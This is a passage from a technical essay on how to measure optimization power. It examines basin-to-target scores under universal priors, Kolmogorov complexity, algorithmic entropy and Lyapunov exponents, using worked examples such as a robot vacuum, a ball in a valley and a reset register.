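The density of U's prior relative to V's therefore lies between 2^(−a) and 2^b for every string. The density bound from the continuous case then implies that the two basin-to-target scores differ by at most a + b bits for any basin and target.

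The commenter under Flint's essay hoped for this kind of guarantee but thought it might be impossible. How useful it is depends on the size of the constant. As a deliberately pessimistic case, Ebtekar and Hutter consider interpreters of 12 gibibytes in each direction, far larger than any practical interpreter that they know of. Even this is negligible in thermodynamics, where it changes an entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. But it would allow two scores to differ by about 2 × 10¹¹ bits, which is far more than the 3.32 bits we got for the robot vacuum cleaner when we counted squares.

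Very large scores would make the constant unimportant, but the universal prior rarely gives them. Suppose a program of length K(T) lists the states in the target T. If we stop it after the first state, we have a description of one member of T that is only a fixed number of bits longer. That member alone has a weight of at least 2^(−K(T)−c) for some constant c, and the basin's weight is at most one, so

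score under the universal prior ≤ K(T) + c.

A goal with a one-megabyte description therefore scores at most about eight million bits, however many atoms have to move to reach it. If the interpreters that let one machine run another's programs are also about a megabyte long, the goal's score can differ between machines by as much as the score itself.

### Rigging the machine

For any two machines the constant is fixed, but there is no limit that holds for all pairs of machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, used this to criticize a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They defined the intelligence of an agent as its total reward over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by its complexity:

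intelligence = sum of 2^(−K(environment)) · (expected reward in that environment),

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter argued that one can simply pick a machine, because complexity depends on it only up to a constant, although they cautioned that the choice can affect how agents compare.

Hibbard showed how strong this effect can be by constructing, for any chosen environment, a machine that outputs it when the program is the single digit 1 and requires a long row of zeros before any other program. The chosen environment then has half of the available weight and all the others together have almost none, so an agent's intelligence is practically half its reward in that environment.

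We can do the same with the vacuum cleaner. Let the program 1 output the square under the sofa, and make every other program start with 101 zeros. The square under the sofa has weight 1/2 and the charging area has at most 2^(−101), so the robot scores at least 100 bits. If the program 1 outputs a charging square instead, the robot scores less than 10⁻²⁹ bits.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extended the criticism to AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and give a large prior weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Depending on the machine used to define the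 intelligence measure, AIXI can score close to zero, and doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

Admitting only machines that can imitate one another with short interpreters may not exclude Leike and Hutter's rigged machines, which are not especially remote from ordinary ones. If AIXI is to obey the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy. Requiring short interpreters also means choosing a reference machine to measure them from. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting machines imitate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looking for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but he found that none exists.

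Ebtekar and Hutter are more optimistic and suggest that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They imagine a machine with a microscopic control head, too small to have much data built into it, but leave a rigorous argument to future work. A limit on size would exclude a machine with an encyclopaedia built in, but not the machine that favours the square under the sofa, which only needs to store the number of one square and count to 101. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes the opposite view, concluding from Leike's results that complexity is an aspect of interpretation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a fixed reference computer in its account of universal agents, which is enough for comparisons within one theory but does not show that the computer is the right one.

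The constant matters less when the universal prior is used for prediction. Changing the machine changes the total number of errors in predicting the digits of a computable sequence by at most a constant, however long the sequence runs. A basin-to-target score is a single number, so no later data can make up for a bad choice of machine.

### Turning states into strings

Complexity is defined for strings, so we also have to choose which string represents each state, and this choice can change the score a lot. For example, a code for whole numbers that Ebtekar and Hutter describe uses 1 bit for 0, 2 bits for 1, 8 bits for 9 and 14 bits for 99. Suppose we number the vacuum cleaner's squares from 0 to 99 and use these lengths in place of K, which no program can compute in general. The robot scores 0.05 bits if the charging squares are numbered 0 to 9, because they then hold most of the weight,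 and 10.60 bits if they are numbered 90 to 99.

Subtracting every number from 99 turns one numbering into the other, so with true complexities the two scores could differ by at most a constant that depends on the length of the subtraction program. In an ordinary programming language, even that short program takes more than ten bits. A less regular numbering can need a much longer conversion program, since a table listing an arbitrary order of 100 squares takes about 525 bits.

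Continuous states need rounding first, because no program can finish printing infinitely many digits, and the rounding brings back the choice of cells.

### Resetting a register

An n-bit register is a row of n memory cells that each store a 0 or a 1. Suppose a circuit sets every cell to 0, whatever it contained. The basin has 2ⁿ states and the target has one, so counting states gives n bits of optimization.

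For the universal prior, let the machine know n, since anyone who describes the register has to specify its length. A fixed program of some length c can then print n zeros for every n. The all-zero string has a weight of at least 2^(−c), and all the strings together have at most 1, so the score is at most c bits. It stays below this limit whether the register has eight cells or a billion. (If the machine does not know n, the all-zero string and the n-bit strings as a whole both lose about K(n) bits of weight, which cancel.)

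If the circuit instead always writes the same string r, chosen once by n coin tosses, counting still gives n bits. The complexity of r is almost certainly about n, so its weight is about 2^(−n), while the whole basin still has at least the fixed share of the all-zero string. The score under the universal prior is then also about n bits. However, one can't confirm this for a particular r. If a short program could prove that some string has a very high complexity, it could search for such a string and print it, and the string would have a short description after all.

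The low score for the reset solves two earlier problems. A program that sets a variable to zero no longer becomes a stronger optimizer when the variable has more memory. Adding idle variables that the system resets to zero also can't raise the vacuum cleaner's score without limit, because the target always contains a state that is easy to describe, with the robot on a charging square and every extra variable at zero. The ball in the valley has a bounded score too, however small the tolerance, because the digits of its distance from the bottom are all zeros once it arrives.

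But the universal prior undervalues the reset for the same reason. It weights each string roughly by the probability that a random program prints it, and random programs often print rows of zeros. A register that has been storing photographs or encrypted files contains nothing like the output of a random program, so the universal prior is a poor default distribution for it.

### Altair's proposal

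Altair uses complexity in the opposite way. In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he suggests that a system is objectively optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state falls. His example is an ice cube, which has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water. He regards this as a fact about the world, not about anyone's knowledge. He adds that a state of lower complexity is more knowable, since observing a few bits lets one predict more of the rest. He was still working on the mathematics when he wrote this.

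For the register, the obvious score is the complexity of the initial contents minus that of the final contents. A typical initial string has a complexity of about n, and the two circuits compare as follows, up to constants:

| Final contents | Counting | Universal prior | Fall in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | n | 0 | n |
| The random string r | n | n | 0 |

The last two columns are reversed because a measure gives a high score to a target with a small weight, and under the universal prior a small weight means a high complexity. Altair's score is high when the final complexity is low. For a typical start and a single final string y, the two scores add up to the result of counting:

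n = K(y) + (n − K(y)).

The first term is the score under the universal prior, and the second is the fall in complexity. Ebtekar and Hutter call the second term the *randomness deficiency* of y and note that it measures how implausible y is as a uniform draw. Altair's score is therefore closely related to a comparison of equal weights with the universal prior.

His score does not require a target or a preference ordering, and it applies to a single run of a system. It also depends on the run's initial state. If the register already contains zeros, the reset scores zero, and the circuit that writes r scores about −n.

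The score works poorly for Flint's builders. Timber scattered at random probably has a more complex arrangement than a finished house, but a neat stack of identical planks has a simpler one, so building a house from the stack would count as negative optimization. If the description goes down to atoms, heat affects the score far more than the arrangement of the timber does. If complexity tracks thermodynamic entropy, losing one joule at room temperature lowers the complexity of the house by about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, far more than any architect's drawings contain. Someone who wants the score to reflect building and not cooling has to choose a coarser description, and is free to choose among many.

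### Reversible motion

If a closed system follows a reversible law that a program can compute, its complexity can hardly fall at all. Suppose the law takes state x to state y, and no other state leads to y. We can recover x from y by applying the law to one state after another until the result is y. A description of y, together with a program for the law f, is therefore a description of x:

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(f) + constant.

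The complexity of the state can fall by at most K(f), the length of the law's description, plus a constant. If the system follows the same law for t steps, we also have to specify how many steps to undo, so the limit becomes K(f) + K(t) plus a constant.

The elapsed time can matter in principle. For example, suppose an n-bit counter goes up by one at each tick and returns to zero after its highest value. If it starts at a random number r, it reaches zero after 2ⁿ − r ticks, and its complexity has fallen by about n bits. Specifying that number of ticks also takes about n bits. For real durations this term is tiny. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that, up to a constant, specifying any duration up to the age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits in units of the Planck time, the natural unit of time in quantum gravity.

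They also prove that a reversible law can't raise the complexity by more than the length of the law's own description when the starting state has nothing to do with the law. So for physical laws that someone can write down, the complexity of a closed system is practically constant. As in the proof that Liouville volume gives closed systems a score of zero, a decrease in one part must be matched by an increase in another.

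Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that tidies a gas by tracking its particles. The demon starts with an empty memory and a system in a complex state x. It copies x into its memory, then uses the copy to reset the system to zero reversibly:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0).

The system's complexity has fallen from K(x) to almost nothing, but the pair has the same complexity as before, up to a constant. No simple reversible law can also clear the memory for every x, because that would erase the last record of x. On Altair's proposal, the demon therefore optimizes the system but not the pair, so the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as it did when we had to decide whether the damped weight included the surrounding air.

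### Algorithmic entropy

For a coarse-grained gas, complexity alone is a poor measure of disorder, because a large cell of microscopic states can have a short name. The computer scientist Péter Gács therefore defined the *algorithmic entropy* of a cell x as

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where π(x) is the cell's Liouville volume. The first term is the number of bits needed to name the cell. The second accounts for the detail that the name leaves out. If we merge 1,024 equal cells into one that has a simple name, log₂ π rises by 10 bits, and for most of the old cells K falls by about as much.

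Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics for this entropy. It applies when the probabilities of the next cell depend only on the present cell. Except with probability δ, the entropy of a closed system falls over a time t by no more than

K(t) + log₂(1/δ) + constant.

Even if we allow a failure probability of at most 2^(−1000), the limit is little more than a thousand bits, far too small to detect in a macroscopic object.

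They argue that algorithmic entropy is more objective than probability-based entropy because it determines how much work one can extract from a particular state. In one of their examples, a robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The probability-based entropy predicts about half a charge of work, which is correct only on average. The algorithmic entropy of the actual state corresponds to either a full charge or none.

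This supports Altair's idea that complexity describes the world and not our knowledge of it. A measure is still needed, namely π. *Uniform Tests and Algorithmic Thermodynamic Entropy* (2023) applies a variant of Gács's entropy to exact states and also defines it relative to a measure. The second law restricts the choice of measure, because its proof requires π to be invariant under the dynamics, as Liouville volume is. With such a measure, a fall in algorithmic entropy is a meaningful quantity for a part of a system that gives off heat, but is practically impossible for a closed system.

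### A charge for complicated targets

Description length can also correct a score that comes from some other measure. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then declares the exact result to have been the target, the result appears to have hit a target with a probability of about one in a billion. Yudkowsky raises this problem in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His answer is that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of the statement itself. He compares this to the minimum message length principle, which prefers the explanation that makes the total description of the data shortest. If a mind's preferences are unknown, some of the evidence has to go towards inferring them.

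For the basin-to-target score, this suggests subtracting the length of the target's description:

net score = log₂( μ(B) / μ(T) ) − K(T).

The random-looking sequence of 30 tosses scores 30 bits, and its description takes about 30 bits, so its net score is about zero. Thirty heads also score 30 bits, and most of that remains after subtracting the description length if the register is long enough, or the language compact enough, for "all heads" to be a short description. With equal weights, the reset of the n-bit register has a net score of about n and the circuit that writes r has a net score of about zero, which matches Altair's results.

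Subtracting the description length K(T) from a target's score limits how often a high net score can arise by chance. Suppose μ is scaled so that the basin has a total of one, and the final state is drawn at random from μ. Each target T with a net score of at least s bits has a probability of at most 2^(−s−K(T)). By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^(−K(T)) add up to at most one over all targets, so the probability that the final state lies in at least one such target is at most 2^(−s). A net score of at least 20 bits therefore arises by chance less than once in a million draws, even if someone chooses the target after seeing the result.

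This solves the problem of hand-picked targets, but μ must still be chosen. It can't be the universal prior, because the score under that measure is at most K(T) + c, and subtracting K(T) would leave no more than a constant. Subtracting the measure's description length as well would exclude some densities contrived to favour one target, because they need long descriptions, but it would not exclude the power maps. Measuring the ball's valley by length in x¹⁰⁰ gives a score of 664 bits, and x¹⁰⁰ takes only a few more symbols to write than x.

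The description length subtracted from a score also depends on the machine, which matters most when the score is small. Describing the ball's target in an ordinary programming language takes more than 6.64 bits, so the ball's net score by distance would be negative, and the plain-case test would fail. This problem disappears when there are many balls. If a thousand balls roll down a thousand valleys, the description "each ball is within 0.01 of the bottom" is hardly longer than the description for one ball, while the score by distance rises to about 6,644 bits. The score by height is still twice as high, so subtracting the description length barely changes the disagreement between the two measures.

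Description length is also of limited help when the target has to be inferred from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward function from its negative. The same behaviour fits someone who pursues a goal competently and someone who pursues the opposite goal in exactly the wrong way, and the two explanations are about equally complex. The ball's target can still be identified, because its motion shows which set it enters and stays in. For a person, whose behaviour may not settle anywhere, a penalty on description length would not reveal what to count as the target.

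### Intervention complexity

Legg and Hutter's measure has another arbitrary element, the reward function that someone has to supply for each environment. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) tries to remove it by deriving rewards from the environment itself, given a function that specifies which resource counts, such as program length, running time or energy. An agent's competence is then its performance relative to the best possible, and its learning efficiency is how quickly that competence improves with experience.

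The result is a family of measures, one for each resource. If the resource is program length, the measure again depends on the choice of machine, because a program's length depends on the programming language. McCane also proves that this version is uncomputable without an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies answers no program can compute. The version that counts actions can be computed in a reasonable time and needs no universal machine. But it requires a list of actions, and the count depends on what is listed. The vacuum cleaner's trip to its charger may be one command in the owner's app or several hundred instructions to its wheels.

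## Quantities that survive a change of measure

None of the measures considered so far passes all four tests. But some statements about optimization hold under every measure, or at least every measure in a large class, so we can make them without choosing a particular one.

### Comparison by inclusion

The robot that lifts the ball over a barrier enlarges the basin without changing the target. The number of bits it adds depends on the measure but is never negative, because the new basin contains the old one and so cannot have a smaller volume under any measure.

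The same argument works for any two systems in one state space. If the first system's basin B₁ contains the second's basin B₂, and the first system's target T₁ lies inside the second's target T₂, then

μ(B₁)/μ(T₁) ≥ μ(B₂)/μ(T₂)

for every measure μ that gives all four sets a positive, finite size.

Almost no other pair of systems has the same ranking under every measure. Let O be the part of a basin outside its target, so that the score is log₂(1 + μ(O)/μ(T)). If some region of O₂ lies outside O₁, adding weight to that region raises the second system's score without limit and never raises the first's. If some region of T₁ lies outside T₂, adding weight to it pushes the first system's score towards zero and never lowers the second's. So the first system ranks higher under every measure only if T₁ lies inside T₂ and O₂ lies inside O₁, apart from regions of size zero. This condition differs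 from plain inclusion only in allowing part of T₂ to lie outside B₁.

Few pairs meet the condition. The targets of the damped and driven springs, whose ranking reversed between amplitude and energy, do not overlap. On the vacuum cleaner's map of 100 squares, suppose one robot reaches a set of five squares from any starting square and another reaches a set of ten. Counting squares, we score the first robot one bit higher. If we pick both sets at random, the set of ten contains all five squares in only about one pair out of 299,000. Two different sets of ten squares never qualify. Flint's tree and his builders have no common state space in which one basin could contain the other.

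When inclusion ranks two outcomes, it doesn't determine the difference between their scores. A ball that comes within 0.001 of the bottom scores at least as high as one that comes within 0.01, but the difference can be any positive number of bits, depending on the measure.

### Growth with precision

We can get a number out of a system by asking how fast its score rises as we tighten the tolerance. An *attractor* is a set that the system approaches in the long run, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle. Let the target be all states within a distance ε of the attractor. If the attractor has dimension d and the state space has dimension D, the target's volume is roughly a constant times ε^(D−d) for small ε, so

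score ≈ (D − d) · log₂(1/ε) + constant.

For example, suppose the basin is a cube with sides of length 1 and the attractor is well away from the walls. The states within ε of a point form a ball of volume 4πε³/3. Those within ε of a smooth closed curve of length 1 form a tube of volume πε², if the curve has no sharp bends and does not pass close to itself.

| Attractor | D − d | Score at ε = 0.01 | Score at ε = 0.005 |
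|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 3 | 17.9 bits | 20.9 bits |
| Closed curve of length 1 | 2 | 11.6 bits | 13.6 bits |
| Closed surface of area 1 | 1 | 5.6 bits | 6.6 bits |

Halving the tolerance adds three bits for the point, two for the curve and one for the surface.

Suppose we change to a measure whose density is smooth and positive everywhere in the cube, including its walls. The density is nearly constant close to the point, so it multiplies the size of every small ball around the point by about the same factor. If the density at the point is eight times its average over the cube, the measure of optimization falls by three bits, to 14.9 bits at ε = 0.01 and 17.9 at ε = 0.005. Halving ε still adds three bits. The density bound gives the same result for any attractor, because the bound does not depend on ε, while the term (D − d) · log₂(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks.

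This also helps with the infinite basin of the square-root program. The program's score depends on how widely the starting estimates are spread, but for each spread, halving the tolerance raises the score by about one bit.

A ball of radius ε may fail to be a proper target, because states can leave it before they return. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, give an example with two variables:

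dx/dt = −2x and dy/dt = 5x − y.

Every state eventually approaches the origin, but some nearby states first move away, with their distance growing at a rate of up to 1.05, so they can leave a disc centered there. Replacing the disc with the slanted ellipse x² + (y + 5x)² ≤ ε² fixes this, because no state ever leaves the ellipse. Its area is πε², the same as the disc's, so the change of shape doesn't affect the score here. In general, it affects only the constant.

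The result does not settle the choice between distance and height, because the density of height relative to distance falls to zero at the bottom of the valley and so doesn't meet the condition. If we state the tolerance as a distance, halving it adds one bit when we measure by distance and two bits when we measure by height. This factor of two accounts for the gap between 6.64 and 13.29 bits. The coordinate (x + x²)/2, whose density is never zero, gives one bit per halving, as distance does.

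The factor also depends on which variables we include. A continuous variable that the system always resets to zero raises D by one and does not change d, so padding a system with such variables works here too, adding one bit per halving for each variable.

The dimension d need not be a whole number. For example, consider a process that starts with a unit square and, at each step, stretches it to twice its height, squeezes it to a third of its width, cuts it in half across the middle, and stands the halves along the left and right edges of the original square. After n steps the states lie in 2ⁿ upright strips, each 3⁻ⁿ wide, with a total area of (2/3)ⁿ. Covering the strips takes 6ⁿ squares of side 3⁻ⁿ, so d = ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.63. With the strips as the target, the score is n · log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits per step. Each halving of the tolerance adds 0.37 bits on average, which is D − d.

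Random noise can supply the tolerance. A system exposed to weak noise wanders in a thin region around its attractor instead of settling exactly onto it. Ott, Yorke and Yorke (1985) conjectured that the volume of this region is proportional to ε^(D−d) for noise of small magnitude ε. They thought experimenters could add noise as a probe.

For chaotic systems, though, d can have two values. Farmer, Ott and Yorke (1983), in *The Dimension of Chaotic Attractors*, distinguish the fractal dimension, which depends only on the attractor's shape, from the dimension of its natural measure, which also depends on how often the system visits each part. They consider the second more important because it is more physically relevant and usually far easier to calculate. Farmer (1982), in *Information Dimension and the Probabilistic Structure of Chaos*, describes it as the rate at which the information in a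 probability density grows with resolution. If a target has to contain the whole attractor, its volume scales with the fractal dimension. If the system can be outside the target one per cent of the time, the target can leave out rarely visited places, and the relevant dimension is that of the natural measure.

### Speed of contraction

We can measure how quickly the states draw together instead of tightening the tolerance. As the states in a tiny ball move, the ball turns into an ellipsoid. The *Lyapunov exponents* are the long-run rates at which the logarithms of the ellipsoid's half-axes grow, so a half-axis with exponent λ changes roughly as e^(λt). There is one exponent for each dimension of the state space, and a negative exponent means contraction.

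An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of its half-axes, so the sum of the exponents is the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of volume. Dividing this sum by −ln 2 gives bits of contraction per unit of time.

- The ball in the syrup has a single exponent of −1, which gives 1.44 bits per unit of time. Over the 4.6 units that it takes to get from the rim to within 0.01 of the bottom, this comes to 6.64 bits.
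- The damped weight on its spring has two exponents of −0.05 per second, and contracts by 0.144 bits per second.
- The stretched and cut square has exponents ln 2 and −ln 3 per step. Their sum is −0.405, or 0.585 bits of contraction per step, even though nearby states in the same strip move apart.

Kuznetsov, Alexeeva and Leonov (2014), in *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations*, warn that some work uses a second definition of Lyapunov exponents, which follows the edges of a small cube instead of the half-axes of an ellipsoid. The cube becomes a slanted box, and the product of its edge lengths can exceed its volume. Exponents defined this way can therefore add up to more than the growth rate of volume.

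To see why the sum doesn't depend on the density, follow a tiny patch of states along a trajectory from x₀ to x_t. If its volume goes from V₀ to V_t, its size under a measure with density ρ goes from ρ(x₀)V₀ to ρ(x_t)V_t, and

(1/t) · ln(new size / old size) = (1/t) · ln(V_t/V₀) + (1/t) · ln(ρ(x_t)/ρ(x₀)).

If ρ lies between m > 0 and M, the last logarithm stays between −ln(M/m) and ln(M/m), so dividing it by t gives a term that goes to zero as t grows. With M/m = 3, the density can change the damped weight's rate by up to 0.026 bits per second when the rate is measured over a minute, and by up to 0.0004 bits per second over an hour.

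The artificial momentum that gave the damped weight a score of zero doesn't meet this condition. It is ordinary momentum multiplied by e^(γt), which has no upper limit and so can cancel the contraction entirely.

Kuznetsov and his co-authors prove that, for a trajectory that stays in a bounded region, each exponent, not only their sum, keeps its value under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small separations by factors that stay between fixed positive limits, so its effect on the average growth rate shrinks to zero over a long time.

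The exponents also determine a dimension, the *Lyapunov dimension*. To calculate it, one adds the exponents from the largest downwards for as long as the total is not negative, divides that total by the size of the next exponent, and adds the number of exponents used. For the stretched and cut square, the result is 1 + ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 1.63, which agrees with the count of small squares. *The Lyapunov dimension and its estimation via the Leonov method* (2016) proves that this dimension, too, is preserved by smooth changes of coordinates with smooth inverses.

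All these rates depend on how time is measured. *(Non)Invariance of dynamical quantities for orbit equivalent flows* (Gelfert and Motter, 2010) studies clocks whose speed depends on the system's state. If the change of clock is regular enough, each exponent is divided by the new clock's average speed, so the exponents keep their signs and the ratios between them. The choice of clock is not seriously disputed for a weight on a spring, but general relativity has no absolute time. Physicists became worried when some changes of space and time coordinates in cosmology turned positive exponents into zero. *Relativistic chaos is coordinate invariant* attributes such results to violations of the conditions under which the exponents are meaningful.

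A faster system does not necessarily have a higher score. If we replace the syrup with one half as thick, the ball's exponent doubles to −2, but its basin, target and score do not change.

### Rough coordinates and finite lists

The smoothness conditions do real work. Height has an exponent of −2 where distance has −1, and the other power maps produce every negative exponent. A rougher coordinate can even remove the contraction rate. Let

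y = 1/(1 + ln(1/x)),

with y = 0 at the bottom. This coordinate still runs from 0 to 1, and both it and its inverse are continuous. The ball's law becomes dy/dt = −y², so a ball released at the rim is at y = 1/(1 + t). It still approaches the bottom, but more slowly than any exponential, and its exponent is zero.

The same thing happens in the insect population, where no resting point is involved. In the original description, a small difference between two populations grows at an average rate of ln 2, or 0.69, per generation. In the relabelling that puts the peak at p = 0.2, the rate is 0.50 for almost every starting value of y.

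Dimensions can change as well. *The Lyapunov dimension and its estimation via the Leonov method* notes that a relabelling that is only continuous can alter a non-integer Hausdorff dimension, one of the standard definitions for fractal sets. Ott, Withers and Yorke (1984) studied coordinate changes that are differentiable except at a few points, and found that these preserve dimension under some definitions but not others. They proposed reserving the word "dimension" for the definitions whose values are preserved. For example, the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have dimension 1/2 when it is calculated by counting the intervals needed to cover them. Squaring every number changes this to 1/3, even though the inverse of squaring fails to be differentiable only at zero.

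In a finite state space, both approaches fail. The vacuum cleaner's score stops rising once the tolerance is smaller than a square, and a robot that jumps between squares has no derivatives from which to calculate exponents. The square-root program looks continuous at larger tolerances, but its stored numbers near √2 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a tolerance of one can be halved only about 50 times. A physical system eventually reaches quantum limits. In practice, therefore, the tolerance can't shrink far enough for the constant to stop mattering, and a constant of three bits can matter a good deal when the whole score is ten bits.

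### The width of the basin

The more serious loss for Flint's purposes is the size of the basin. His essay, *The ground of optimization*, calls an optimizing system robust if its basin is deep and wide. Krakovská and her co-authors have an example that shows how little the surviving quantities depend on width. With a for a number between 0 and 1, let

dx/dt = x(x − 1/a)(x + a).

States between −a and 1/a move to zero, and states beyond those points move away from zero. Near zero the law is approximately dx/dt = −x for any a.

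| a | Basin | Exponent | Gain per halving of ε | Score by length at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 bit | 9.97 bits |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 10 | −1 | 1 bit | 12.30 bits |
| 0.01 | −0.01 to 100 | −1 | 1 bit | 15.61 bits |

The exponent and the gain per halving are the same for all three systems. The width appears only in the constant, which is the part that a new density changes.

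The review divides measures of resilience into those based on how fast a system recovers and those based on how large a disturbance it can withstand. Krakovská and colleagues point out that the recovery rate near an attractor does not depend on the state space further away. Basin volume and basin stability do, but neither is preserved under a general change of coordinates. The shortest distance from the attractor to the basin's edge is preserved only by changes that preserve distances. In the example above, this distance is *a*, which shrinks as the basin gets wider, so someone who fears a push to the left would rank the three systems in the opposite order.

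In high dimensions, behaviour near the attractor is an even poorer guide. Casiulis and Martiniani calculate that a typical point of a d-dimensional cube is about √(d/3) times as far from the centre as the faces are, or 4.6 times as far in 64 dimensions. The largest ball that fits inside the 64-dimensional cube fills about 10⁻³⁹ of its volume, so if the cube were a basin, nearly all of its starting states would lie outside that ball.

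One surviving quantity describes the edge of a basin, though not its width. If we know a starting state only to within ε and it lies near the edge, we can't tell where the system will end up. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) defined an exponent for how the volume of these doubtful states shrinks with ε, and related it to the fractal dimension of the boundary. A smooth edge has an exponent of 1, so halving ε halves the doubtful volume. If the edge is fractal enough that the exponent is 0.1, halving that volume requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

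### Ranges of scores

Someone who wants to keep the basin's width in the score can report a range over many measures instead of a number from one. Statisticians do something similar when they can't agree on a prior. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, fix a lower measure L and an upper measure U and admit every measure Q with

L(A) ≤ Q(A) ≤ U(A) for every region A.

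They then calculate the highest and lowest averages that these measures allow. Puri and Ralescu, in *Strong Law of Large Numbers with Respect to a Set-Valued Probability Measure*, recommend the idea when the prior probability is not known precisely.

For the basin-to-target score, the extremes are easy to find. The score is lowest when the target is as heavy as possible and the rest of the basin, O, as light as possible, and highest the other way round. It therefore runs from

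log₂(1 + L(O)/U(T)) to log₂(1 + U(O)/L(T)).

Let L be length along the slope and U twice that length, so that no place on the slope gets more than twice the weight of another. For the ball, O has length 0.99 and T has length 0.01, so the lowest score is log₂(1 + 0.99/0.02), or 5.66 bits, and the highest is log₂(1 + 1.98/0.01), or 7.64 bits.

Two systems can have overlapping ranges even when one scores at least as high as the other under every measure in the class. With the same limits, now applied to amplitude, the damped spring scores between 2.46 and 4.25 bits and the driven spring between 3.39 and 5.29. Any measure that applies to one spring also applies to the other, and the springs share a basin, so the driven spring's lead is log₂ of the ratio of the damped target's size to the driven target's size. The damped target's size lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and the driven target's between 0.05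 and 0.1, so the lead lies between 0 and 2 bits, and no measure in the class puts the damped spring ahead.

Someone still has to choose the limits L and U. In statistics, this choice matters less as observations accumulate, and DeRobertis and Hartigan show that their upper and lower averages converge to the true value. For the ball, observations can narrow the range only if the measure is meant to describe where balls actually start, and they can't determine whether to count places by distance or by height.

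A class of measures that includes both distance and height has to be wide. Distance has density 1 and height has density 2x. At each point on the slope, let the lower density be the smaller of these and the upper density be the larger. The ball's score then ranges from 6.25 to 13.60 bits. This range is slightly wider than the one from 6.64 bits under distance to 13.29 bits under height, because the class also contains measures that follow height in one part of the valley and distance in another.
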